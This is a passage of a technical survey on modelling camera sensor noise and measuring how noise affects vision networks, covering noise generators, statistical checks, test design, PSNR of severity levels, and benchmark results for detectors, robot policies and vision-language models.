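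*sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) describes one such generator, NAFlow. Its invertible network converts noisy images into Gaussian variables and back, with a separate Gaussian for each of 34 combinations of phone model and ISO setting. Given a noisy photograph from an unidentified camera, NAFlow calculates how well each combination fits, mixes their Gaussians accordingly and generates new noise from the mixture.

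*Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for camera labels during training as well. Its generator, PNG, extracts two descriptions from a sample of real noise. One captures overall properties such as strength, and the other captures how each pixel's error relates to its neighbours' errors. A diffusion-type network then creates new noise that fits both descriptions and the clean image.

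Ko and colleagues trained denoisers on the output of several noise generators and tested them on real smartphone photographs. The PSNR was 37.55 dB after training on PNG's noise, 37.22 dB on NAFlow's and 37.63 dB on real noise. On PolyU, a set of photographs from other cameras, the denoiser trained on PNG's noise scored higher than the one trained on real smartphone noise, at 37.93 dB against 36.34 dB. Generated noise cannot be more realistic than the real noise it imitates, so a denoising score must also reflect other things, such as the variety of the training images.

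Learned generators are a reasonable choice when the ISP is inaccessible, but they have two drawbacks for a matched test. PNG still needs pairs of noisy and clean photographs from each new camera it imitates. It also has no setting for photoelectrons or temperature, so the engineer cannot easily test the network at half the light or at 80 °C. When raw images are accessible, calibration gives more control and is easier to check.

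### Checking the model against new frames

Wherever the parameters come from, the engineer should compare simulated frames with real ones not used in the fitting, preferably from other exposures and another day. Subtracting two real frames of a static scene and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ isolates the random noise at its single-frame strength. The same calculation on two simulated frames gives the simulated noise to compare with it.

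To check a noise model, the engineer has to compare the statistics of simulated and real frames, because comparing them pixel by pixel does not work. Even a perfect model produces different random noise from the real camera, so the two noise variances add, and the PSNR between a simulated and a real noisy frame is about 3 dB lower than between a clean and a noisy one.

**Histogram.** Zou and Fu, and Ko and colleagues, compare two histograms using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of real errors in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of simulated ones. It is zero if the histograms are identical. PNG's average was 0.019 on the phones it was trained on and 0.085 on three outside datasets. If both distributions were Gaussian, these values would mean the simulated noise was about 15% and 38% too strong. Plotting a separate histogram for each brightness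 level, with a logarithmic vertical axis, makes heavy tails visible.

A histogram ignores where the errors are in the image. When Ko and colleagues added the part of PNG that describes neighbouring pixels, the divergence fell only from 0.0287 to 0.0261. But that part captured real structure in the noise, which raised a classifier's accuracy at identifying the phone behind a noise sample from 82% to 94%.

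**Variance curve.** The simulated variance should match the real variance at every brightness, and also at light levels and gains between those used for fitting. For a phone, the real frames should show textured scenes, because a blank wall may trigger the smoothing that Bhatt and Kaiser found.

To test for spatial correlation, the engineer can calculate the correlation between each pixel's error and its right-hand neighbour's, then repeat this at larger distances. With 512 by 512 pixels, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.002, so a value of 0.02 is clear evidence of structure. In finished images, the correlated areas range from a single pixel to more than 25 pixels, according to earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite.

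Averaging along each row makes faint horizontal stripes obvious. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide with independent noise of 5 DN per pixel, the row averages should vary by only 0.11 DN. Row noise of 1 DN would raise this to 1.0 DN. Averaging along columns reveals vertical stripes in the same way.

Konnik and Welsh looked for repeating patterns with a spectrogram, which shows how much of the noise occurs at each spatial frequency. Independent noise gives a flat line. They then divided the total variance by the variance of the flat part, which gives 1 if there is no pattern. At 90% of saturation, the ratio was 1.079 ± 0.020 for the real sensor and 0.998 for the simulation. In a dark frame with a shorter exposure, it was 0.999 for both. The simulation therefore lacked a pattern that appeared mainly in bright images, and a test using only dark frames would have missed it.

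Subtracting one frame from another removes fixed patterns, so these need a separate check. Averaging 64 dark frames removes most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. The engineer can then compare its spread, stripes and hot pixels with those in the simulation.

### Choosing the test conditions

A matched test has four main settings: light level, exposure time, gain and temperature. A camera's automatic exposure control chooses the exposure time and gain to suit the light, so testing every combination wastes effort. Settings recorded in real use are a better guide. For a driving camera, these might give one condition for daylight, one for dusk and two for unlit roads, one with a cold sensor and one with a hot sensor.

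The engineer then photographs a grey card in each condition, subtracts the black level from the raw signal and divides by $K$ to get the number of photoelectrons. If $K$ is 0.1 DN per electron, a signal 20 DN above the black level means 200 photoelectrons. With read noise of 3 electrons, the standard deviation of the total noise is $\sqrt{200 + 9}$, or 14.5 electrons, and the SNR is 13.8. If the network receives finished images, the program must undo the processing of the test images, add this noise and process them again.

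### Repeated draws and paired comparisons

If each run of the program draws one new noisy version of each test image, the score changes slightly from run to run. Repeating the random draws shows how large this variation is, but it does not replace a larger set of images.

Suppose an engineer tests a network on 500 images, with ten noise draws per image, and it classifies 90% of the noisy images correctly. Treating the 5,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But if the network always fails on the same 50 images, the extra draws add no information, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/500}$, or 1.3 points. The actual standard error usually lies between these two values.

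The bootstrap gives an interval without any assumption about this. A program picks 500 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten results for each image together. It calculates the score, then repeats both steps a few thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval. With video, the program should pick whole sequences, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. The method also works for mAP and mIoU, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

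When comparing networks, the engineer should save the noisy images and give every network the same ones. Suppose network A classifies 900 of 1,000 noisy images correctly and network B 880. If each had received its own noisy images, the difference of 2 points would have a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 4.7 points, which leaves open which network is better. With shared images, only disagreements matter. If A alone is right on 30 images and B alone on 10, the standard error of the difference is

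$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - (30-10)^2/1000}}{1000} = 0.0063,$$

and the interval shrinks to about 0.8 to 3.2 points. The same pairing helps when comparing a network's scores on clean and noisy versions of the same images.

### What zero failures prove

Rare failures require large numbers of draws. If a network fails with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of no failure in 3,000 draws is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

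$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If a test has no failures in 3,000 draws, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the bound after n draws without a failure is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.16%.

A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so that rate means 108 failures an hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure an hour would take about 324,000 independent draws without a failure.

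The draws must also be independent samples of the conditions that the claim covers. A hundred noise draws on each of 30 images make 3,000 draws, but they only bound the average failure rate on those 30 images. A claim about a camera's normal use requires 3,000 different scenes, each with its own noise.

### Severity numbers and measured distortion

A test report should state how strong the noise was in the images that reached the network, because severity numbers are a poor measure of it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the distortion at every level of 59 image degradations from three software collections. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies each one to the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a large object detection dataset. The table gives the PSNR in dB for noise in the style of ImageNet-C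 and for two noise types from ARNIQA, a collection designed for research on image quality. A lower PSNR means stronger noise.

| Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Shot | 22.1 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Impulse | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Speckle | 23.3 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| ARNIQA white noise | 30.2 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
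| ARNIQA multiplicative noise | 36.3 | 29.4 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 19.7 |

Gaussian and shot noise are well matched at every level. Speckle is weaker, and its level 5 is about as strong as level 4 of the other ImageNet-C noises. The steps between levels are also uneven. Speckle's PSNR falls by 4.5 dB from level 2 to level 3 but by only 1.9 dB from level 3 to level 4.

The differences between collections are much larger. ARNIQA's white noise is also Gaussian, but its strongest level is weaker than level 2 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. At level 3, the two differ by 9.7 dB, so the ImageNet-C images contain more than nine times the squared error. A detector could therefore pass a level 3 Gaussian noise test from one collection and fail the same level from the other.

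PSNR also includes the effect of clipping. Level 5 Gaussian noise has a nominal standard deviation of 97 DN, but its PSNR of 10.6 dB corresponds to a root mean square error of about 75 DN.

Measuring the images can also expose software faults. ARNIQA's impulse noise had a PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels, a value that Becker and colleagues use for images with practically no change, so a detector would appear immune to this noise. ARNIQA's JPEG compression had a PSNR between 0.5 and 5 dB. Replacing every picture with plain mid-grey would give at least 6 dB, so the JPEG values almost certainly come from an error in the software or its use.

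Becker and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv10 on all the degraded images and repeated the test with three other detectors. At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally lowered YOLOv10's mAP more than ARNIQA's did, which fits their lower PSNR. They warn that PSNR describes a distortion's strength but does not predict how hard it makes the task. ImageNet-C's brightness change at level 3 has a PSNR of 12.9 dB, almost the same as Gaussian noise at level 4. The brightness change leaves most edges intact, while the noise covers them with grain. A matched test should therefore report PSNR together with the measured gain, read noise and number of photoelectrons.

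## What the tests have found

Strong noise has lowered the scores of almost every network in the published tests. The results vary much more on which type of noise does the most harm, largely because researchers chose different noise strengths. Comparing the results requires a common scale, and some papers report scores without the numbers needed to calculate one.

### The Málaga studies

Researchers at the University of Málaga ran two tests of sensor noise. The first, *The effect of noise and brightness on convolutional deep neural networks* (2021), measured image classification. Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues, who ran the second, summarise the first test's results. Poisson noise had no substantial effect, Gaussian and uniform noise had a moderate effect, and speckle, salt-and-pepper noise and darkness could lower accuracy significantly. The summary does not give noise strengths, so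 it does not show which type is more harmful at equal strength.

The Poisson result has some support from outside Málaga. *An Assessment of Image Distortion on State-of-the-art Robotic Vision Model* (Steffens, Messias and colleagues, 2021) found that Poisson noise only slightly lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of most convolutional networks. Even the mildest shot noise in ImageNet-C is far stronger than that of a normal exposure, so AlexNet's high error rate under it doesn't necessarily contradict this finding.

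The second Málaga study, from 2024, tested eight pretrained object detectors on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. The detectors were three sizes each of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. YOLO locates and classifies objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. For each of four noise types, Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues combined ten noise levels with ten brightness factors from 0.1 to 1.0. This gave 400 settings per detector, a few of them identical. The study did not include speckle.

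They present the mAP values as heatmaps and describe the main results in words:

- **Poisson noise**, with gains of 0.01 to 1.0 DN per electron, did most damage in the darkest images. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored best overall, but the largest YOLOv5 did better in the dark.
- **Gaussian noise**, with standard deviations of up to 22.5 DN, steadily lowered mAP, especially in dark images. The largest YOLOv8 scored best.
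- **Uniform noise**, with limits of up to ±22.5 DN, had a similar but smaller effect, and the same detector scored best.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** caused a sudden collapse beyond a certain replacement rate, which differed between detectors. Its effect was so large that brightness hardly mattered.

The comparison may exaggerate the losses of detectors that assign low confidence values, because all eight detectors reported only objects with a confidence of at least 0.5. mAP normally counts less confident detections too. In one example, a detector found a television in every version of a picture, but its confidence fell as the noise increased. If confidence drops from 0.55 to 0.45, a correct box counts as missed.

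### How much of the ranking comes from the chosen ranges

The noise ranges in the 2024 study differ greatly in strength, although their numbers look similar. The table converts them to root mean square error at a pixel value of 128, ignoring clipping. The error is $\sqrt{128K}$ for Poisson noise, $\Delta/\sqrt{3}$ for uniform noise and $\sigma$ for Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a pixel black with probability $p$ and white with probability $p$, so the error is $\sqrt{p(128^2 + 127^2)}$.

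| Noise | Non-zero settings | Error at weakest setting (DN) | Error at strongest setting (DN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | $K$ = 0.01 to 1.0 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Uniform | $\Delta$ = 2.5 to 22.5 | 1.4 | 13 |
| Gaussian | $\sigma$ = 2.5 to 22.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper | $p$ = 0.03 to 0.27 | 31 | 94 |

The reported damage and the error both increase from uniform to Gaussian to salt-and-pepper noise. The weakest salt-and-pepper setting is stronger than the strongest setting of any other type. The strongest salt-and-pepper setting replaces 54% of all values, twice the share in ImageNet-C's severity 5. If the program draws the noise for each colour channel separately, about a tenth of the pixels keep all three original values at that setting.

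The uniform settings added weaker noise than the Gaussian ones, so they would do less harm even to a detector that responded only to noise strength. The finding that uniform noise does less harm is therefore no evidence that its flat distribution is easier to handle.

Three of the noise types can be compared more fairly within the tested settings. At full brightness, Poisson noise with $K = 0.8$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 10$ and uniform noise with $\Delta = 17.5$ all have an error of about 10 DN at mid-grey. Salt-and-pepper noise would need $p = 0.003$ to match them, a tenth of its smallest non-zero setting, so this study cannot show whether it is still the most harmful type at equal strength.

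The strengths of the two noise types differ even more in dark images. At a brightness factor of 0.1, a mid-grey pixel falls to 12.8 DN. The strongest Poisson noise falls to 3.6 DN, which gives an SNR of 3.6. The strongest Gaussian noise stays at 22.5 DN, so the SNR is only 0.6. The formulas therefore explain some of the difference between the two noise types in the dark.

The ranking also does not show which noise source matters most in a camera. All the non-zero Gaussian settings are stronger than the read noise of most commercial sensors, while half of the Poisson settings use realistic gains.

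### Small objects and single pictures

In his 2023 thesis, *Impacto del Ruido Gaussiano y el Brillo en Redes Neuronales*, which preceded the 2024 study, Ángel Ruiz tested the same eight detectors on 1,000 COCO images with Gaussian noise from 0 to 22.5 DN. He concluded that low and intermediate noise hardly affected the detectors, while strong noise considerably reduced their average precision. Noise could also enlarge a predicted box so that it included background.

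The detectors struggled with small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels) even in the best conditions. The smallest YOLOv5 reached an average precision of about 0.4 for large objects but less than 0.05 for small ones. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 reached about 0.6 for large objects and 0.25 for small ones. A detector with a clean score of 0.05 can lose at most 0.05, so subtracting the noisy score from the clean one makes small-object detection look robust. The share of the clean score that remains under noise is a better measure.

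In the 2024 study, large objects remained detectable under considerable salt-and-pepper noise, even in dim images, while small ones were very difficult to detect. This suggests that noise also impairs the detection of small objects proportionally more.

Ángel Ruiz also reports YOLOv8's average precision on two individual pictures. The first shows a room with 20 labelled objects, and the second shows an umbrella, a pickup truck, a person and a car.

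| Gaussian noise (DN) | Room, full brightness | Room, 40% brightness | Street, full brightness | Street, 40% brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 13.5 | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 22.5 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.450 | 0.675 |

Under noise, the detector did better on the darkened street picture than on the bright one, contrary to the general trend. With only four objects, one extra detection can change the score substantially. Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues similarly found that their detector missed a clock in the original picture but detected it after darkening. They suggest that a little noise or darkness can help with some objects. This is possible, but a few examples could also be due to chance, since any small change to an image can push a borderline detection across the threshold in either direction.

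### Several disturbances at once

Vehicle engineers often use "noise" more broadly, to mean anything that disturbs a sensor's output. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts a framework for laser distance sensors to cameras and classifies 30 noise factors. Li and colleagues then modelled two that they consider independent and always present, obstruction of the view and distortion by the windshield. They applied the models to camera images, separately and together, and measured the effect on neural networks that detect objects.

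The loss from both factors together was not the sum of the separate losses. Neither factor is random sensor noise, so the experiment does not provide a score for noise of a given strength. But there are good reasons to expect that losses from sensor noise also don't simply add to those from other factors, and the combined loss can be larger or smaller than the sum.

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.50 and loses 0.30 under each of two disturbances. It cannot lose 0.60 under both together, so adding the separate losses overestimates the combined loss. Now suppose another detector works normally up to a total noise of 10 DN and fails above it. Two independent noises of 8 DN are harmless separately, but together they amount to 11.3 DN and cause a failure that testing each noise alone would not reveal.

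The 2024 Málaga study combined each noise type with darkness but never combined two types of noise. A single picture taken at night contains shot noise, read noise and often stripes. A network's performance on such pictures is hard to predict from separate tests, so engineers should test the combination directly.

### Recognising what people are doing

In RoHOI, the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, a network has to find a person and an object and identify the action connecting them, such as riding a horse. The table gives average precision on V-COCO, a set of about 10,000 photographs with 29 kinds of action. The noise scores are averages over five severity levels.

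| Network | Clean | Shot | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDN-L | 65.9 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 24.2 |
| GEN-VLKT-L | 65.9 | 60.6 | 40.5 | 28.4 | 20.4 |
| MUREN | 69.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| RLIPv2 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| SAMPL | 71.1 | 68.1 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 42.2 |

The first three networks had little loss under shot noise and very large losses under salt-and-pepper noise and speckle, the same order as in the 2021 Málaga study. This agreement is weak evidence about the noise types themselves, because Wen and colleagues describe the severity levels in words, not numbers. They compare their strongest speckle to heavy rain on a windshield. The shot noise was probably much weaker than ImageNet-C's, which made Kamann and Rother's segmentation networks lose most of their score.

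Differences between the networks are easier to interpret because all of them were tested with the same noise. MUREN and RLIPv2 differ by less than one point on clean images, but RLIPv2 scores 24 points higher under salt-and-pepper noise. Wen and colleagues attribute RLIPv2's robustness to its training on a large collection of images with text. However, RLIPv2 also uses a Swin Transformer to extract image features, whereas MUREN uses a ResNet-50, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

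SAMPL, Wen and colleagues' own method, has the same architecture as RLIPv2. During training, it hides parts of the people and objects so that the network has to use the rest of the scene. This raised the scores under all four noise types by one to two points, although the training included no noisy images. In one example with salt-and-pepper noise, RLIPv2 mistook sitting for riding, possibly because an animal was nearby, while SAMPL recognised the action correctly.

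### Robot control

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. An error can affect everything that follows, because the next image depends on what the robot has just done.

Liu and colleagues tested vision-language-action models in two robot simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0. They converted the rendered pictures into approximate raw images and changed one property at a time. Exposure had the largest effect. The models tolerated mild noise after the program restored the brightness, but their success fell rapidly once the noise was moderate. World-action models, a related type that also predicts how the scene will change, failed at lower noise levels. On RoboTwin, one vision-language-action model still completed some tasks under high noise, while a world-action model failed almost completely.

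This description does not define "mild" and "moderate" in photoelectrons or DN, so an engineer cannot use it to set a camera specification. The bit-depth results are more specific. Vision-language-action models were still stable at three bits but declined clearly at two, while world-action models began to weaken earlier. Reducing the bit depth affected both types less than changing the other properties did.

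A further experiment varied the simulated lighting. With a fixed ISP, the model PI-0.5 completed 96.8% of LIBERO tasks in normal light, 59.6% in low light and 3.6% in extremely low light. With Liu and colleagues' processing stage, which combines six raw frames to reduce noise and learns to adjust brightness and colour, it completed 96.1%, 89.2% and 38.7% in the same conditions. Much of the failure in low light was avoidable without changing the model. The experiment did not separate the effect of denoising from that of brightness correction.

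*StableVLA* (2026) gives success rates for individual noise types at severity levels 3 to 5. Its corruptions have the same names as ImageNet-C's. If they also have the same settings, Becker and colleagues' PSNR measurements on COCO give the approximate strength of each level. The table uses these measurements to compare Gaussian noise and speckle on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Noise and level | Approximate error (DN) | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
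|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.2 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Gaussian 3 | 41 | 71.4 | 96.6 | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| Gaussian 4 | 56 | 50.6 | 93.0 | 67.8 | 28.8 |
| Gaussian 5 | 75 | 9.4 | 83.0 | 41.8 | 3.4 |
| Speckle 3 | 38 | 70.2 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 71.8 |
| Speckle 4 | 47 | 55.8 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 56.2 |
| Speckle 5 | 59 | 36.8 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 29.4 |

At the same severity level, speckle lowers success rates much less than Gaussian noise, but most of the difference disappears when the two are matched for strength. At level 5, the robot completed 29.4% of the long tasks under speckle and 3.4% under Gaussian noise. Speckle at level 5 is about as strong as Gaussian noise at level 4, under which the robot completed 28.8%. In the same matched comparison, success rates were similar for the object tasks, but speckle's was somewhat higher for the goal tasks and clearly lower for the spatial tasks, so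 the type of noise still seems to matter for some tasks.

This comparison is approximate because speckle strength depends on brightness, and the simulated scenes may be brighter or darker than COCO photographs. Chance also affects the rates. They are all multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 attempts per rate. If so, the difference between two independent rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

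Shot and impulse noise were similar to Gaussian noise in estimated strength and, at most levels, in effect. The effects varied much more between tasks than between these noise types. Gaussian noise at level 5 rarely stopped the robot from completing the object tasks, but it made the robot fail nearly all the long ones. Longer tasks give errors more opportunities to occur. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten succeed only 35% of the time.

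On a second simulator, CALVIN, the policy scored between 0.45 and 0.47 under all four noise types, compared with 0.46 on clean images. Its score was almost as stable under strong blur, so it may have made little use of fine visual detail in CALVIN. The stable scores are therefore poor evidence of robustness to noise.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, on 49 kinds of image change, including Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise. The models were often robust to severe noise, but changes to the geometry or resolution lowered their accuracy by up to 34 percentage points.

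On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, turning the picture upside down hurt performance more on average than any of the four noise types at the highest level. This comparison depends on how strong the noise was at that level. Saxena and colleagues took the corruption types from ImageNet-C but set their own low, middle and high strengths, so their results do not show how the models would perform at ImageNet-C's severity 5.

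Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the image. This lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points on MMBench but by only 7 to 17 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. A model can therefore appear robust on MMMU-Pro because it guesses the answer from the text. To correct for this, they divide the drop in accuracy from a corruption by the drop from removing the image. A 5-point drop from a corruption is 10% of the image's contribution if removing the image lowers accuracy by 50 points, and 50% if removing it lowers accuracy by 10 points.

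For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, this ratio averaged −6.8% over all corruptions, which means accuracy rose slightly when the images got worse. The rise was about half a point on 532 questions, so it could easily be chance.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, some kinds of blur, and snow. This is compatible with the VLM-RobustBench findings, because noise can do more harm than many ordinary corruptions and still do less than the severe geometric changes in that benchmark. *Response Wide Shut?* also found the models' final answers more robust than the internal representations it tested, so testing the image encoder alone might overstate the damage to the answers.

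### Large pretrained encoders

*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers other networks can use, trained on images without labels. A classifier trained on its output had the best ImageNet-C result among the encoders compared. But that result is an average over corruptions that are mostly not noise, so it does not guarantee a good result under noise.

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained image models on ImageNet with Gaussian noise alone. The table compares four sizes of vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. All four used the same patch size, image size and training method, including pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the usual 1,000-class version.

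| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with Gaussian noise (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| Base | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 |
| Large | 85.8 | 76.6 | 9.2 |

The published table omits the standard deviation of the noise, so the scores are useful only for comparing the models. Each increase in size reduced the loss, and the largest model lost about a quarter as much as the smallest. More pretraining data also seems to help. A base model trained only on the usual 1,000 classes lost 16.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the base model in the table.

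Kim and colleagues nevertheless consider model size much less important than patch size and image resolution. They measure robustness by how many places a model gains or loses in the ranking of all 1,174 models after the noise is added. A model can do better on this measure than a more accurate one. A base model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels gained 506 places but classified only 58.4% of noisy images correctly, while the version with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gained 375 places and classified 62.2% correctly.

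In these tests, vision transformers trained on labelled images generally withstood Gaussian noise better than those trained on captioned images with CLIP. A large and varied training set therefore does not guarantee robustness to noise.

### Patterns across the tests

The order of the noise types changes from test to test:

| Test | Order from least to most harmful | Noise strength |
|---|---|---|
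| Málaga, 2024 (detection) | Uniform, Gaussian, salt-and-pepper | Up to 13, 22.5 and 94 DN at mid-grey |
| RoHOI, CDN-L (interactions) | Shot, Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, speckle | Described only in words |
| ImageNet-C, AlexNet (classification) | Speckle, Gaussian, shot | 77, 97 and 104 DN at mid-grey at severity 5 |
| *StableVLA*, long tasks at level 5 | Speckle, impulse, Gaussian and shot about equal | About 59 DN for speckle and 75 to 77 DN for the rest |

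Speckle noise is the most harmful type in one test and the least harmful in two others. Where the noise strengths are known or can be estimated, stronger noise mostly does more harm. Without a comparison at equal strength, it is not safe to conclude that networks generally tolerate one type of noise better than another.

Darkness lowered scores more consistently in the Málaga studies, Liu and colleagues' robot simulations and RAW-Bench. Images with salt-and-pepper noise in the 2024 Málaga study were an exception, probably because the noise had already destroyed so much of the image. Most of these tests did not brighten the dark images, so they do not show how much of the loss came from noise.

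Larger models are more robust in some comparisons but not in others. In Kim and colleagues' table, only model size varies, and the effect is large. RoHOI includes four networks with both a smaller and a larger ResNet backbone. For three of them, the larger version's average score over all 20 corruptions was 2 to 3 points higher, but for the fourth it was lower. Between model families, other differences can outweigh size. Averaged over all corruptions on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 3.9% of the image's contribution, while the much larger InternVL3.5-14B lost 6.0%.

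Clean accuracy is also an unreliable guide to robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the robustness and accuracy of vision-language models were only weakly correlated. MUREN and RLIPv2, for example, have almost the same clean scores but differ greatly in robustness.

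## Why noise breaks networks, and what training changes

Noise enters a network through its first filters, which can weaken it or amplify it several times. The damage also depends on how the network rescales values between layers, which details it relies on and how close the image is to a decision boundary. Training can change all of these, but a network that gets better at handling one kind of noise doesn't always get better at handling others.

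### How a filter passes noise on

A convolutional network starts by sliding small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels in its window by weights $w_i$ and adds the products. If the pixel errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

$$\sigma_{out}^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

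A 3-by-3 average has nine weights of 1/9. Their squares add up to 1/9, so the filter divides the noise by 3. A Laplacian filter, which responds to edges and isolated points, has a weight of 4 in the centre and −1 at the four direct neighbours. The squares add up to 20, so the filter multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

A filter's response to the object matters as much as the noise. Suppose a vertical edge separates two areas that differ by 20 DN, and the noise is 10 DN. Next to the edge, the Laplacian responds with 20 DN and has noise of 45 DN, for an SNR of 0.45. A filter that subtracts the three pixels on the left of its window from the three on the right responds with 60 DN and has noise of 24 DN, for an SNR of 2.4. Both filters find the edge perfectly in clean images, so training on clean images does little to favor the second.

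The formula applies only to independent errors. If a blotch of noise is much wider than the window, all the errors in the window are nearly equal. Averaging then barely reduces them, while the Laplacian mostly cancels them because its weights add up to zero. Smoothed noise in a finished image therefore affects a network differently from the independent noise in most tests.

Many networks set negative values to zero after filtering. In a uniform area of the image, this raises the average of the Laplacian's output from zero to $\sigma_{out}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $\sigma_{out}$ is the standard deviation of the output noise. If the image noise has a standard deviation of 10 DN, the new average is 18 DN. Later averaging cannot remove this constant false signal.

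### Shifted activation statistics

Such shifts can disrupt batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks use between layers. It subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, both measured on the training images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but 5 and 2 on noisy ones. After normalisation, the noisy values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, instead of 0 and 1, and the later layers were not trained on such values.

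*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation by measuring the statistics again on the corrupted images, which requires neither labels nor retraining. ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Its accuracy on clean images is about 76%, so the correction recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. The ImageNet-C averages cover all 15 corruptions, not only noise.

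A few images give unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues mix the new values with the old ones. For $n$ new images, the mean becomes

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{train} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{new},$$

where $N$ sets how much the training statistics count. With $N = 16$ and eight new images, the new mean has a weight of one third. Adapting to a single image already lowered the mCE to 71.4%. Without the training statistics, the method needed about eight images to do better than no correction at all. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that updating the statistics helps.

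The explanation does not fit every network. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% mCE, but the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images hardly changed (51.7% to 51.6%). A larger version with the same pretraining got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Most vision transformers calculate their normalisation statistics from the current input, so they have no stored values to correct.

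The correction also assumes a varied set of images taken under the same conditions. Successive frames from a car may all show the same stretch of road, and the new statistics would then reflect the road as well as the noise.

### Reliance on fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shading and high ones carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent noise has equal energy at all of them, so it obscures fine detail first.

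Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed how much networks can depend on fine detail. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network classified more than half of the images correctly, although people could see almost nothing in them.

They then added one wave at a time, always at the same strength, and measured the error rate at each frequency. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. This fits an earlier observation that such training improves accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it under fog and reduced contrast, which mainly change low frequencies.

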